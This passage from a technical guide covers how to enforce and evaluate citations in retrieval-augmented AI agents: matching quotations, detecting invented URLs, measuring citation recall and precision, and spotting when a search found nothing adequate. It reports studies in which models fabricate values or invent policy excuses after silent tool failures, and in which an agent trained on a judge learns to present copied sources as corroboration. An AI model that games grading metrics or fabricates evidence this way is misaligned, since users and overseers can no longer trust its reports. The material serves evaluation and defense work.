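1. A search system retrieved passages for a question, and the model drafted several answers without citations.
2. A second model checked each sentence against the passages and added a citation wherever it found support.
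3. The researchers kept the best-supported answer and trained the first model to reproduce it, including its citations.
4. They also trained the model to mark the sentences that no passage supported.

When AGREE's trained model marked a sentence as unsupported, the system used that sentence as a new search query. On five sets of questions, AGREE often improved grounding by more than 30% in relative terms over prompting or adding citations afterwards. The models are old now, and an unsupported sentence can be a poor search query. In the railway example, searching for "group day tickets have a 28-day deadline" would probably return the passage on single tickets.

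Neither a prompt nor training guarantees anything about a particular answer. Poudel and colleagues distinguish three levels of "grounding strictness", which differ in what happens to unsupported sentences. With *best-effort grounding*, the system puts passages in the model's input but does not require support for each claim, so unsupported sentences reach the customer. *Soft grounding* uses rewards, critique or revision to make such sentences less likely, but the customer still sees any the model writes anyway. *Hard grounding* requires the system to find support for each unsupported sentence, revise it or withhold it.

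All 13 of the main systems in their survey used best-effort or soft grounding. GopherCite, from 2022, came closest to hard grounding. They also found no experiment that changed only the strictness, so nobody has measured its effect separately. Hard grounding also makes a system withhold correct answers when the search fails or the check wrongly rejects them. That seems a good trade for refund deadlines, since a wrong answer can cost the customer money and a withheld one only takes up some staff time.

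### An enforcement procedure

Code can make part of the requirement hard, whichever model writes the answer. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Assign an identifier to each retrieved passage.** Software labels the passages P1, P2 and so on, and stores the text of each with its document and date. A passage keeps its label for the whole conversation.
2. **Accept only those identifiers.** Software extracts the citations from the draft and rejects any identifier it did not assign. It also rejects a sentence with no citation, unless the sentence is on a list of exemptions. *GRASP* (2026), a system that drafts the related-work sections of research papers, makes a similar check by looking up each author and year in the bibliography it received.
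3. **Match quotations character by character.** The quoted words must appear in the cited passage, not just somewhere in the store.
4. **Return failures to the model.** The message should give the exact reason, such as "P3 is not in the search results", and the software should limit the number of attempts.
5. **Delete or flag what still fails.** The software should remove the sentence along with its citation. Removing only the citation would leave the unsupported claim in place.

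Wenzel calls a similar sequence "detect-bounce-strip". In a later revision, Wenzel adds a notice whenever the software strips a citation, so a reviewer can see that something is missing.

Suppose the search for the group day ticket returns two passages. P1 reads "Customers may claim a refund on a single ticket within 28 days of the date of travel", and P2 covers season tickets. The agent drafts two sentences, and the software sends the second back to the agent once.

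| Sentence | Citation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| You have 28 days from travel to claim a refund on a single ticket. | P1: "on a single ticket within 28 days of the date of travel" | Accepted |
| The same deadline applies to group day tickets. | P3: "Group tickets follow the single-ticket rule" | Rejected, because there is no P3 |
| The same deadline applies to group day tickets (second attempt). | P1: "Customers may claim a refund within 28 days" | Rejected, because these words do not appear together in P1 |

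The software now deletes the sentence about group day tickets. The remaining text is true and properly cited, but it doesn't answer the customer's question, and she could easily assume that it applies to her ticket. Here it is safer to replace the deleted sentence with a flag, such as "I could not find a source for the deadline on group day tickets". The flag should not state that no such rule exists, because a failed citation doesn't show that. "Designing escalation when evidence is missing" covers replies in which every sentence fails.

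The matching rule needs some tolerance. Zhang and colleagues ignored differences in capital letters, spacing, and the style of dashes and quotation marks. Otherwise, they would have rejected almost a quarter of Claude Haiku 4.5's citations over formatting alone. They also accepted quotations with an ellipsis if the remaining pieces appeared in the right order. The railway should not accept these, because "Customers may claim a refund … within 28 days" would pass even though it leaves out the words that limit the rule to single tickets.

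The procedure can't detect a genuine quotation attached to the wrong claim. If the agent had quoted "within 28 days of the date of travel" from P1 to support its sentence about group day tickets, every check would have passed. "Checking that each citation supports its claim" deals with this problem.

Software can also prevent invalid identifiers from appearing. When a model runs on the developer's own computer, Citeformer, a small open-source project, removes the invalid options each time the model chooses a token. With a hosted model, it requests a structured answer in which each passage has a list of citation numbers, and the provider rejects any number outside the permitted range, a method documented in Citeformer's *OpenAIBackend*.

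Both methods save a round of correction, but they may also hide signs that the agent has no source. In the worked example, the invented P3 was such a sign. If the agent could choose only P1 or P2, it might have cited P1 straight away. The format should at least allow an empty list of citations, so that the agent can mark a sentence as unsupported.

### What the providers supply

Some model providers now handle the first steps. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that developers can turn on when they send documents with a question. Software splits plain text and PDF files into sentences, or uses blocks that the developer has prepared. The answer comes back in pieces, each with a list of the passages that support it. Each citation gives the cited text, which the software extracts from the document, and its location as a range of characters, pages or blocks. Developers can also send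 a title and background notes that the model can read but not cite.

Anthropic guarantees that these citations point to real places in the documents. It reports that in its own evaluations the feature cited the most relevant quotations significantly more often than prompting did. But it doesn't guarantee that every piece of an answer has a citation. If a developer asks for only JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, the response may contain few or no citations, and the request won't return an error. The feature can't cite scanned PDFs with no extractable text. The railway would still need its own check for missing citations.

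Cohere's models also return citations as structured data. In the example in Cohere's *RAG Citations*, each citation marks a stretch of the answer and gives the identifier that the developer assigned to the source document. OpenAI's guide leaves more work to the developer. It supplies a citation format, sample instructions and code for extracting citations, and tells developers to validate the result before showing it to users. It recommends that the model output only a stable identifier for the source and that the developer's software work out the exact place to highlight.

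### Invented web addresses

These methods work best when the designer controls the documents. On the open web, many agents write out the URLs of their sources, and some of those URLs never existed.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten models and agents cited in answers to 100 research questions. They requested each page and, if it didn't load, looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They counted a broken address as stale if the archive had a copy, which showed that the page had once existed, and as invented if it had none.

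Between 3.0% and 13.3% of addresses were invented, depending on the model, and between 5% and 18% were broken, either because they were invented or because the page had disappeared. Rao and colleagues treat the figures for invented addresses as lower bounds, but they could also be too high, because a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would count as invented.

Two of the ten were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. Together they invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that searched within a single query. Most of this difference comes from Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which invented 13.3% of its addresses and supplied nearly three-quarters of the deep research total. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight single-query models. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented only 4.8% when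 it ran a single search, so something about the longer process seems to have raised its rate. Rao and colleagues suggest that Google's agent may blend addresses from several pages, and that OpenAI's may be limited to pages it has visited, but they couldn't inspect how either system works.

All the broken links from four of OpenAI's simpler systems were invented rather than stale, as one would expect if the systems wrote some addresses from memory. But each system supplied only about 300 to 400 addresses, so this finding is based on at most a few dozen broken links per system.

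All ten systems are now well out of date. Amani and colleagues found a lower rate in the everyday chats they studied, possibly because the models were newer, the answers were shorter, or both.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool to check web addresses as they worked. The tool, 83 lines of code, labels an address as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. The models answered 435 questions from experts in a range of fields and could replace bad links before finishing. The share of links confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

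The true rates are probably somewhat higher. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits or required payment. When the researchers opened 600 of the unclassified addresses in a real browser, 11% were dead, which could add one or two percentage points to the share of broken links.

The checker also worked only if the model acted on its results. In an early trial, a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the checker and then proposed the same rejected addresses again. Some conversations went through up to 14 rounds of correction, and 48 invented addresses still remained. In the final answers, 7.5% of links were not live. A program could have removed the rejected addresses, whatever the model did, by deleting them all after the second attempt.

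An agent that cites sources by identifier avoids most of this problem. The model writes an identifier such as "P4", and software replaces it with the address recorded when the page was retrieved. The model therefore cannot invent the address, though the page may still go offline later.

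## Checking that each citation supports its claim

Code can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but checking whether it supports the claim requires reading and comparing the two. A person can do this for a handful of replies, but for thousands, companies and researchers usually use another language model.

### How the check works

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. **Split the answer into claims.** Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "The same deadline applies to group day tickets" becomes "A customer has 28 days from travel to claim a refund on a group day ticket".
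2. **Decide which claims need a citation.** *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, gives the checker a rule for this. Concrete facts, numbers, comparisons and attributions need a citation. Introductory phrases, restatements of the question and summaries of claims already cited do not.
3. **Fetch the cited text.** The checker needs the version that the agent read, with enough of the surrounding text to show which tickets a rule covers.
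4. **Test whether the text entails the claim.** A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the claim. It isn't enough that both are about refunds, or that the claim is plausible.
5. **Record the verdict.** The record should include the passage and a reason, so that a person can review it.

For the refund question, where P1 is the passage on single tickets, the record might look like this:

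| Claim | Cited text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A customer has 28 days from travel to claim a refund on a single ticket. | P1 | Supported |
| A customer has 28 days from travel to claim a refund on a group day ticket. | P1 | Not supported, because P1 covers only single tickets |
| Refunds arrive within five working days. | None | Not supported, because the claim needs a citation and has none |

The audit framework DeepTRACE uses two grids of statements and sources. One records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources support it. Comparing the grids shows whether each citation supports its statement, and also where an agent had the right source but cited another.

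### Citation recall and citation precision

*Citation recall* is the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by their cited sources. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claim beside them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes citation recall as the standard measure for research agents.

Suppose an answer contains 10 claims that need a citation. Six of them have support, from nine citations in all, because some have more than one. Three others each have a citation that doesn't support them, and the last has none. That makes 12 citations, so:

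$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims that their citations support}}{\text{claims that need a citation}} = \frac{6}{10} = 60\%$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}} = \frac{9}{12} = 75\%$$

An agent could score well on one measure and badly on the other. If it made the same 10 claims and its only citation supported one of them, precision would be 100% and recall 10%.

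Partial support complicates both measures. If one page gives the length of a deadline and another gives the date it runs from, neither supports the whole claim alone, so a recall test should check the claim against both pages together. A precision test needs a rule for citations that support only part of a claim. *DEEPRUBRIC* uses a lenient rule that accepts a citation if it supports "some key points" of the statement. P1 might well pass under that rule as a citation for the group day ticket, since it does give a 28-day refund deadline. Because studies can use different rules, their precision figures are hard to compare.

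### How often real pages fail to support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested this on 14 models with a web search tool. The models wrote cited reports on research questions from two public benchmarks, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. Software extracted each sentence with its citations and fetched the cited pages. The researchers then tested whether each link opened, whether the page covered the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the specific facts, numbers and dates. A language model judged topic and support. These are the results for seven of the models:

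| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

More than half of the citations in GPT-5.4's reports didn't support the sentences they were attached to, but a test for broken or invented addresses would have found almost nothing wrong with them. Some newer models scored lower than earlier versions, with Opus 4.6 below Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

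Onweller and colleagues call the last measure factual accuracy, but it is closer to citation precision, because it tests agreement with the cited page and excludes sentences without a citation. Parts of the method probably make the figures too low. The checker failed citations in uncertain cases, and it tested each citation alone, so a sentence that combined two sources could fail against each. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it wasn't meant to cover.

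The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper reports. The share of questions on which each model produced a usable report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%. Those shares can't come from 130 questions, so each model may have answered only about 30.

Other tests produced higher figures. Rao and colleagues report that, on DeepResearch Bench's own measure, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o3 Deep Research got nearly 66% of its citations right on another benchmark, FINDER. The models and scoring rules differ too much for a ranking, and most of these systems are now several versions old.

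Onweller and colleagues also varied the limit on tool calls for two of the models. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations whose sources supported the claim fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's share had already fallen to 45.9% at ten calls. The scores for working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%.

They attribute this to the model mixing up which fact came from which page when its input contains many pages. That may be right, but an agent limited to two calls may also write simpler reports, with fewer specific claims to get wrong. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The result doesn't contradict Chaganti's finding that longer excerpts increased support, because Chaganti gave the model more text from each source rather than more sources.

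A general quality score can miss faults that a claim-by-claim check finds. In *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, Wu (2026) checked each claim in a set of reports and found that strong systems could leave out key evidence and attribute claims to the wrong source even when their overall scores stayed stable.

### How far to trust the checker

All of these figures depend on a checker that makes mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues compared their checker, which ran on GPT-5 mini, with people on 50 sentences from an open-source research system. Two people gave each sentence one of six labels, which included "no citation needed" and "insufficient citations", and a third settled disagreements. The checker chose the same label as the people for 76% of the sentences. With only 50 sentences, the true rate of agreement could easily be ten points higher or lower.

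Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.62 between the checker and the people's final labels, and 0.71 between the two people before the third stepped in. So the checker did a little worse than a second person would have, on a task harder than answering yes or no. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their checker after reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand, but give no agreement figure.

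Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. In *DeepFact* (2026), unassisted experts with PhD-level training correctly judged only 60.8% of claims whose correct verdict the researchers already knew. Those claims came from research reports, and judging them probably took more work than comparing a sentence with one clause of a refund policy.

A stricter checker wrongly approves fewer claims but leaves more of them without a verdict. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks the claims in research papers and labels a claim "supported" only if the evidence passes a threshold. With its standard threshold, the rate of false "supported" labels was 6.8%, and the system reached a verdict on 77.6% of claims. A more lenient threshold raised these figures to 10.4% and 84.7%.

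#### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate checker can raise more false alarms than true ones when errors are rare. Suppose 5% of an agent's claims are unsupported. The checker catches 90% of those, and it wrongly flags 5% of the supported claims. Out of 2,000 claims:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Supported claims | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
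| Total | 185 | 1,815 | 2,000 |

Only 90 of the 185 flags are right:

$$P(\text{unsupported} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.05}{0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 49\%$$

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common unsupported claims are. If 40% of the claims were unsupported, as in some of Onweller and colleagues' results, 92% of the same checker's flags would be correct. As an agent improves, a larger share of an unchanged checker's flags will be false.

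In this example, deleting every flagged sentence would remove 95 good sentences along with 90 bad ones. It makes more sense to have a person check the flagged sentences again, or a model that is unlikely to repeat the first model's mistakes. Deletion may still be worthwhile where a wrong answer does much more harm than a withheld one, as with refund deadlines.

False alarms also distort the measured error rate. The checker flags 185 of 2,000 claims, or 9.25%, although only 5% are unsupported. A team that has measured the checker's catch rate and false alarm rate on claims labelled by people can correct for this:

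$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false alarm rate}} = \frac{0.0925 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 5\%$$

#### Small error rates in long reports

A low error rate per claim can still leave most long reports with an error. If 2% of claims are unsupported and the errors are independent, the chance that a report of 60 claims contains at least one is

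$$1 - 0.98^{60} \approx 70\%$$

The checker described above would reduce the rate of unnoticed errors to 0.2% per claim, and the chance that a report contains at least one to about 11%. This would require someone to review about four flagged claims per report, three of which would be false alarms.

Errors are probably not independent. An agent that misreads one source may get several claims wrong, so errors will cluster in some reports. For the same 2% error rate, clustering lowers the chance that a given report contains an error but raises the number of errors in the reports that have them. A two-sentence reply about refunds that makes two claims is much less likely to contain an error than a report is, with a chance of about 4%.

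### When several citations come from one source

Suppose the agent finds the 28-day deadline on the railway's refund page, in a travel magazine and on a ticket reseller's site. All three pages support the claim, so citation precision is 100%. But if the magazine and the reseller copied the railway's page, the agent has only one piece of evidence. If three independent sources each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%, but if two of them are copies of the third, that chance is still 10%.

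Copying is common in the news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. In a labelled sample of 150 matching pairs, 82% involved real dependence, mostly agency stories, articles shared within a media group and licensed content. The rest shared only standard text such as login notices. The 18.9% figure is probably still an underestimate, because the search covered only about 28% of the full collection and many articles' near-copies were in the part left out.

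*ECHOSPEC* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) describes the main result of *Evidence Laundering* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) as showing that deep research agents treated paraphrased copies of one false claim as independent support. Zhou and colleagues reduced the effect with a "provenance gate", which counts pages that share a wording template as one source. This kind of gate can miss copies that don't share a template, and it acts only on pages the agent has already fetched. Yang and colleagues instead train the agent to keep searching, as discussed in "Why models answer without evidence, and how training changes it".

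*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) compared twelve models using 100 sets of five web pages, written about invented people and places so that no model could know the answers. In one set, every page gives 1204 as the founding date of a town called Veramoor, but the citations lead back to an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. Seven models presented such claims as established in 29% to 96% of cases. The other five (GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models) did so in 0% to 5%. These five also accepted 79% to 100% of similar claims that had independent primary records behind them, so their low rates weren't simply due to caution.

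Some of the five may have reacted to the forum post's own admission rather than to the pattern of copying. Jiao and colleagues therefore wrote all the pages in the same neutral style and changed only which page cited which. The table shows how many of 100 claims a model called established when the pages had one origin, and when they had two:

| Model | One shared origin | Two independent origins |
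|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus clearly used the citation trail. The pages were fictional and always showed their citations, so the test can't measure how often agents make this mistake on the open web, where copied pages often don't name their source.

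Copies without such links are hard to detect. Metales and colleagues' text-matching software recognised 92% of reprints that they had cut and lightly edited, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had rewritten. A second test measured how many of the names in a report were missing from an earlier, similar report. It separated the rewrites from independent reports of the same event almost perfectly, but it recognised only 17% of articles that journalists had based on the same source.

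Detecting copied reports helped even when the detection was imperfect. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into about 15,000 real articles and showed two small models, phi4 and Llama 3.2, only one report from each group of detected copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57–67% to 9% for plain copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details. The models also accepted fewer true claims, with a drop of 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2.

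### A test in six layers

A score for support alone can't reveal copied sources or ignored contradictions. In August 2026, the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that no benchmark yet covered the whole chain from claim to citation, passage and reliability of the source. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, have since proposed a test that covers more of it. A judge reads the question, all the retrieved documents and the cited answer, then works through up to six layers:

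| Layer | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | A main claim cites an existing document on the right topic. |
| 2 | At least two cited sources support the claim. |
| 3 | Those sources go back to at least two independent origins. |
| 4 | The answer acknowledges any conflict among the sources. |
| 5 | If the sources agree, the answer claims neither more nor less than they support. If they conflict, it attributes each position to its source. |
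| 6 | If the sources conflict, the answer weighs their authority, date and internal consistency. |

The judge stops at the first layer the answer fails and gives that layer's number as the score. An answer that passes every applicable layer gets a 7.

The researchers applied the test to 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, all of which had already passed an automatic check of the final answer. Only 85 passed every layer of the test. Another 85 cited sources that weren't independent, which was the most common failure, and 32 missed a conflict. Because 23 lacked a valid citation, a check for the presence of citations would have passed most of the answers that failed. These results come from one service and may not hold for others.

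Judging all six layers is harder than judging support. On 1,160 test cases, open-weight models without special training gave exactly the right score 22% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. A 4-billion-parameter model trained for the task reached 84% with a fraction of the computation used by the best of those models.

The test suits questions on the open web better than questions about a company's own rules. The railway's policy is the authority on its refund deadlines, so an answer about single tickets needs no other source, but an answer citing only the policy would fail at layer 2. Authority also affects the score only when sources conflict, so an answer could get full marks by citing two independent but unreliable pages that agree.

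### Raising the score without improving the answer

Each measure has an easy shortcut for raising the score. A team can end up using these shortcuts without intending to deceive anyone, because choosing prompts by their scores, or training an agent on them, tends to favor whatever raises the scores.

Adding trivial claims can raise both recall and precision. If the answer with 10 claims and 12 citations gains ten easy statements, such as "The railway sells single tickets", each with one good citation, recall rises from 6/10 to 16/20 (80%) and precision from 9/12 to 19/22 (86%), although the four unsupported claims remain. A checker can limit this padding by scoring only claims that help to answer the question.

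An agent can raise its citation precision by citing only its safest claims and stating the doubtful ones without a source. Measures computed only on cited sentences, such as Onweller and colleagues', don't detect this. *DEEPRUBRIC* accounts for it by giving a recall score of zero to every claim that needs a citation and lacks one. Attaching every retrieved document to every claim can raise recall while lowering precision, so a team should report both measures.

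*Vaguer claims are easier to support.* "Refund deadlines apply to many tickets" would pass an entailment test against the railway's documents, but it gives the customer no information about her group day ticket. Layer 5 of the six-layer test penalises an answer that claims less than its sources support. However, the specially trained judges did worst on this layer when the sources agreed.

*Copies can pass as independent sources.* Zhao, Hao and colleagues rewarded a search agent for scoring higher with their trained judge, and its average score from a separate judge rose from 2.8 to 4.2. They point out that when all the retrieved documents trace back to one original source, no honest answer can score above 3. A higher score on such a question means either the judge made a mistake or the agent has learned to present copies as corroboration.

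Padding and vagueness are less useful to an agent if evaluators list the facts that a good answer must contain before the test. Wu measures the share of these facts that an answer includes, called necessary-fact recall, alongside unsupported claims and wrong attributions. For a question about single tickets, the list would include the 28-day deadline. For the group day ticket, it would include the fact that the policy documents give no deadline, so a reply that only made well-cited claims about other tickets would fail.

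## Detecting that the search found no adequate source

A search returns the nearest passages even when none answers the question. When the railway's agent searches for the group day ticket, it therefore receives five passages in the same format as when it searches for a single ticket. Either the agent has to recognize from the text that the passages don't answer the question, or another component has to detect this.

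A high ranking doesn't establish that the search found an adequate source, because a passage can be relevant without being sufficient. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026), which concerns agents that answer from records of past conversations, borrows this distinction from the law of evidence, where relevance is judged for each exhibit and sufficiency for the whole record. The passage on single tickets is relevant to the customer's question because it covers refund deadlines, but five passages like it would still not give the deadline for her ticket.

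### Five kinds of missing evidence

| Case | Example at the railway | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the store | No document mentions group day tickets. | No passage supports an answer, and rephrased searches don't help. |
| Partial answer | The customer asks about the deadline and the fee, and the documents give only the fee. | Check each part of the question separately. |
| Conflicting or outdated sources | One page gives 28 days and a later notice gives 14. | Compare the dates and scope of the passages. |
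| Failed tool or unreadable file | The search times out, or the policy is a scan with no extractable text. | Check for error codes and empty files. |
| False premise | The customer asks why the railway cut the group ticket deadline to 14 days, but it never did. | Check what the question assumes before answering it. |

A model can sometimes answer a question even when a document is missing. *EviBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about products, does not require abstention if the remaining sources answer the question. It counts a conflict only when sources disagree about the same fact, product and specification and nothing resolves the discrepancy. The correct response is then to abstain and name both sources. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026) covers resolvable conflicts between medical abstracts, where the model is expected to choose the better-supported conclusion, for example by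 preferring a randomised trial to preliminary findings. At the railway, the date of the later notice would resolve the conflict. An outdated page is harder to detect when the store holds nothing newer to compare it with.

False premises are easiest to overlook in questions that take several steps to answer. A customer might ask for the deadline on "the ticket that replaced the family pass", even though nothing replaced it. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) tests search agents on questions of two to five steps and records when the evidence for declining appeared and whether the agent then stopped.

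*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in the second AVeriTeC shared task, an automated fact-checking competition, scored above 0.1 on claims with too little evidence or conflicting evidence.

When a source covers only part of a question, unsupported claims in the reply are easy to miss because much of the reply is correct. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) gave two small models a short reference text and a three-part question, and varied which parts the text covered. By default, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Instructing the models to answer only from the text and admit any gap reduced these rates to 0% and 6%.

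The remaining errors mostly overstated the text, such as turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a requirement for all programmes. These errors are hard to count because the result depends on the judging model. When Mohammadi switched to a stronger one, the share of covered parts with an added claim rose from 2% to 17% for Haiku and from 8% to 19% for Llama. The test also has only 30 cases, all written by one person.

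### When the tool itself fails

A failed tool call should be the easiest case to detect, because software often records the failure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing the model this record matters. They wrote 1,024 requests for values that only an internal tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made every tool call return something unusable. They counted two kinds of dishonest response: giving a value that the tool's output didn't support, and declining for an invented reason, such as a company policy.

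The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash under a typical deployment prompt, on the 688 requests that fell within the tool's stated purpose:

| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| A redacted value | ok | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable data | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| Nothing | ok | 8.1% |
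| Data cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

When the tool reported an error, the model reported it too. The obvious remedy is for software to turn silent failures into explicit errors before the model reads them. Sethi and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. The railway's software would return an error when it could not extract any text from a scanned policy.

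Adding a prompt instruction to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before each answer cut dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9%. The same instruction helped in the standard prompts of three frameworks for building agents, although in one of them, CrewAI, 6.1% of responses were still dishonest, down from 28.3%. None of the nine frameworks examined specified what a model should do when a tool fails.

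Every tool call in the benchmark failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. A builder should also test how often the model writes "FAILED" when the tool has worked.

A search that finds no answer is harder to handle than a timeout. The search runs correctly and produces no error, so the system has to infer that it found no answer.

### What insufficient passages do to answers

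Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, gave this problem a definition that later work has built on. For a question *Q* and retrieved passages *C*,

$$C \text{ is sufficient for } Q \iff \text{some } A' \text{ is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given } C$$

A system can apply this test without knowing the right answer. But the test doesn't require the passages to be true, so an outdated page that states a clear deadline counts as sufficient. Ambiguous passages can be insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't show which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas.

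Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the definition to 115 pairs of questions and passages, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of them. On the 52 pairs whose passages people had labelled insufficient, five models answered wrongly 15% to 40% of the time and abstained 50% to 73% of the time.

Retrieval also made models less likely to abstain. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this change is welcome, because many of the passages contained the answer. Worryingly, though, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Google's open model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages, but 66.1% with insufficient ones. This comparison probably overstates the effect, because the first figure appears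 to cover all the questions and the second only those for which the search failed, which may be harder.

Models also answered 35% to 62% of benchmark questions correctly despite insufficient passages. Some of these answers came from memory, some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and some were possible because the passages filled a gap in what the model already knew. Joren and colleagues therefore used the sufficiency verdict together with the model's own confidence estimate to decide which answers to block, rather than blocking every answer that lacked sufficient passages. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10%. The railway has less reason to allow answers without sufficient passages, since a correct guess about its refund rules is still an unsupported claim.

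Google has since built the idea into a product. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, describe an agent that reads the retrieved passages and a draft answer, identifies what is missing and starts a new search for it. The system answered 90.1% of questions correctly on a benchmark of questions that need several searches, even when it had to choose among four document collections. This result supports continuing to search when the answer exists, but it doesn't show whether the agent stops when there is nothing to find.

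### What each signal costs

The signal that takes the least computation is the score that the search system gives its top passage, and many deployed systems discard passages that score below a fixed limit. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) tested this signal with 11 search models on 28 datasets, using AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen successful search above a randomly chosen failed one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On questions that required logical reasoning, the top score's AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.61, because passages on the right topic scored highly even when they did not meet a condition in the question, such as "group day ticket".

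The spread of the scores is more informative. If *s*₁ is the top score and *s*ₖ the score of the last passage returned, then

$$\text{score gap} = s_1 - s_k$$

Suppose the top passage scores 0.85 for both of the railway's questions. For the single ticket, the fifth passage scores 0.55, so the right clause stands out. For the group day ticket, the fifth passage scores 0.80 because several passages are about equally close to the question. Using the gap between the first and fifth scores, or a similar measure, raised AUROC by up to 0.16, though AUROC on the reasoning questions still reached only about 0.59 to 0.65.

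Veselý, Průšek and Franc (2026), in *Your Retriever Already Knows*, compared more elaborate signals for a Czech nuclear regulator that can't send its documents to outside companies. They trained a small predictor on 24 features, mostly describing the pattern of scores, and set it against a reranking model, which reads the question together with the top passage, and a language model that judged whether the retrieved pages were sufficient. These are the results on a public benchmark of 14,514 questions:

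| Signal | Time per question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Top score alone | 0.007 milliseconds | 0.593 |
| Predictor trained on 24 features | 2 milliseconds | 0.856 |
| Reranking model plus four score features | about 1 second | 0.683 |
| Language model as judge | 6.3 seconds | 0.649 |
| Predictor and judge together | 6.3 seconds | 0.863 |

The judge was overconfident when the search had failed, giving those results an average confidence of 0.77 before correction. But it was a fairly small local model reading images of pages with its reasoning mode off, so a stronger judge might do much better. The predictor had the advantage of being trained by Veselý and colleagues on labelled questions from the same field as the test. Its AUROC fell to 0.706 on fields outside its training data, so a builder without labelled examples shouldn't expect to match the figure in the table.

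#### Changing the names in the evidence

Another method tests the answer rather than the search. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Worlds*, replace the names in the question and passages with invented ones and check whether the answer changes to match:

1. The model answers the original question from the original passages.
2. Software makes three altered copies, each replacing every name consistently with an invented name of the same type.
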